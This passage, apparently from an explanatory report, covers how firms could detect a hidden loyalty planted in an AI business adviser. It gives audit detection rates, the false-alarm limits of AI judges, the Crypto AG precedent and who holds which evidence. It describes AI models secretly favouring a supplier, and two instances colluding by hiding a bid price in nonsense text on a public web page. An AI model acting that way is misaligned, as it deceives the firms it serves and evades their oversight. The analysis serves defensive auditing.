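| As above, plus the conditions that trigger it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| It might be a secret loyalty, plus whom it favors | 10% | 17% | 13% |
| Both the conditions and whom it favors | 40% | 50% | 40% |

The first four rows give the detection rate of the best of five questioning methods, each tried 30 times on each model. The last row comes from an automated auditor that held 20 conversations with each model, so it isn't directly comparable.

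The fourth row uses the best method's results, which makes the auditors look more successful than they were overall. Across all five methods and all three sizes, auditors who knew whom the model favored succeeded in 21 of 450 attempts, or just under 5%. Auditors at each of the three lower levels succeeded in none of 450.

The five questioning methods produced no confirmed detections on ordinary Qwen models. A confirmed detection with one of them would therefore be strong evidence against A's adviser, but a clean result would offer little reassurance. A detection by the automated audits would be weaker evidence because they raised false alarms on ordinary models.

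An auditor who doesn't know the beneficiary could test every possibility, but with 200 companies that might benefit, 30 possible trigger conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would take 120,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and recommend starting with the most likely candidates. A's managers could begin with the companies that gained when A lost.

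Lamerton and Roger also suggest examining the model's internal activity, citing earlier research in which simple classifiers used it to detect planted backdoors. A's managers could do this themselves with a downloadable model such as Llama, but with Claude or GPT they would need the vendor's cooperation.

### Searching ordinary advice for hidden aims

An AI model could also read the adviser's everyday output and flag anything manipulative. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested ten models as judges. The researchers generated responses to 4,000 prompts, half of them containing an obvious example of one of ten hidden aims. Favoring the supplier's steel would count as what they call commercial manipulation, which includes recommending affiliated products without disclosing the affiliation.

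The AI judges did much better when they were told which aim to look for. Without that information, OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulative responses, up from 22%. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but wrongly flagged 66% of the innocent ones, up from 15%. Newer models might make better judges, but real manipulation would probably be subtler than these examples.

False alarms are again the main problem when manipulation is rare. In one category, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the manipulative responses and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. When half of all responses were manipulative, about four in five of its flags were correct. Srivastav and colleagues calculate that a review of 1,000 outputs would produce 5 correct flags and 243 false alarms. They call this a 5% manipulation rate, but 5 in 1,000 is 0.5%. At a true 5%, about 18% of the flags would be correct, compared with 2% in their example.

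If only 5 outputs in 1,000 are manipulative, the judge can wrongly flag no more than about 0.5% of innocent outputs for half its flags to be correct. GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate was almost 50 times that. Counting flags wouldn't reliably reveal the manipulation either, because an entirely honest adviser would get about 240 flags per 1,000 outputs, give or take 14, and five manipulative outputs would raise the expected total by only about four.

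### How Crypto AG came to light

Rival governments once bought cipher machines from the same compromised supplier. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption equipment to more than 120 countries, including India and Pakistan. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company. They had weaknesses built into many of the machines so that they could read customers' messages. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

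Each machine exposed its own user's secrets to the same hidden owners without needing to coordinate with the others, which makes this a case of unlinked disloyalty. Only the agencies could compare what the two sides were writing.

Some customers and employees were suspicious for decades, and engineers at the company noticed weaknesses in the designs. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who didn't know who owned the company, and held him for nine months. After his release he spoke publicly about his suspicions, and several newspapers investigated. The company denied the allegations, and many governments continued to buy from it.

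The owners' own account of the operation finally exposed it. In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF published an investigation based on a classified CIA history and a BND oral history. These documents described who had ordered the cipher weaknesses and why, whereas a weak cipher alone could have been a mistake.

If someone planted a loyalty to the steel supplier in A's adviser, there might be similar evidence, such as payments or messages to a vendor employee. If the preference arose by accident in training, there would be no written plan to find, and investigators would have to rely on the model's behavior and internal activity.

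### Who can see what

The evidence is divided among several parties, and A's managers have access to only a small part of it.

| Evidence | A's managers | The vendor | An outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's requests and the advice it received | Yes | Only if it keeps them | With A's permission |
| B's requests and the advice it received | No | Only if it keeps them | With B's permission or a court order |
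| Access logs for stored data | For A's own account, if the product provides them | For stores it runs | With permission from whoever holds them |
| Full reasoning traces | Often only a summary | Only if it keeps them | With permission from whoever holds them |
| Weights and internal activity | Only for models that anyone can download | Yes | With the vendor's cooperation, or for downloadable models |
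| Training records | Rarely | Yes | With the vendor's cooperation |

A can't get B's records simply by asking the vendor, and B can't get A's bids that way either. Anthropic treats a customer's content as confidential and may share it only with its own staff, agents and advisers who need it, unless the law or a court requires disclosure. It normally has to notify the customer of any such required disclosure.

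The vendor may not have both sets of records. If A buys Claude directly and B buys it through Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic normally can't see into B's instance, according to Anthropic's terms. Certain advanced models are an exception, and Anthropic's retention and review policies for them also apply on third-party clouds.

Only someone with access to both sides can examine a link directly, because each side's records contain only half of it. For example, A's log might show its instance adding a line of apparent nonsense to a public web page, and B's log might show its instance reading that page an hour later and then lowering its recommended bid. Each entry might look harmless alone, and an auditor would need both to see that the nonsense contained A's price.

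If A's instance only guesses what its copy will recommend to B, there is no message between them for an auditor to trace. The auditor could instead compare that guess with what B's instance did recommend, then rerun A's instance, changing only the model named as B's adviser. If A's mark-up changed, the advice probably depended on a prediction about the other side.

A vendor that holds both firms' records could do this work itself, but neither firm should rely on its word alone if the suspected goal benefits the vendor. METR's investigation at OpenAI is a partial precedent for an outside audit, although all the agents there worked for one company. For A and B, an outside auditor would need the vendor's cooperation and permission from both firms, and would have to request the logs before they expired. If the vendor had kept nothing, the auditor would need each firm's own records, and a court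 order if B refused to hand over its records.
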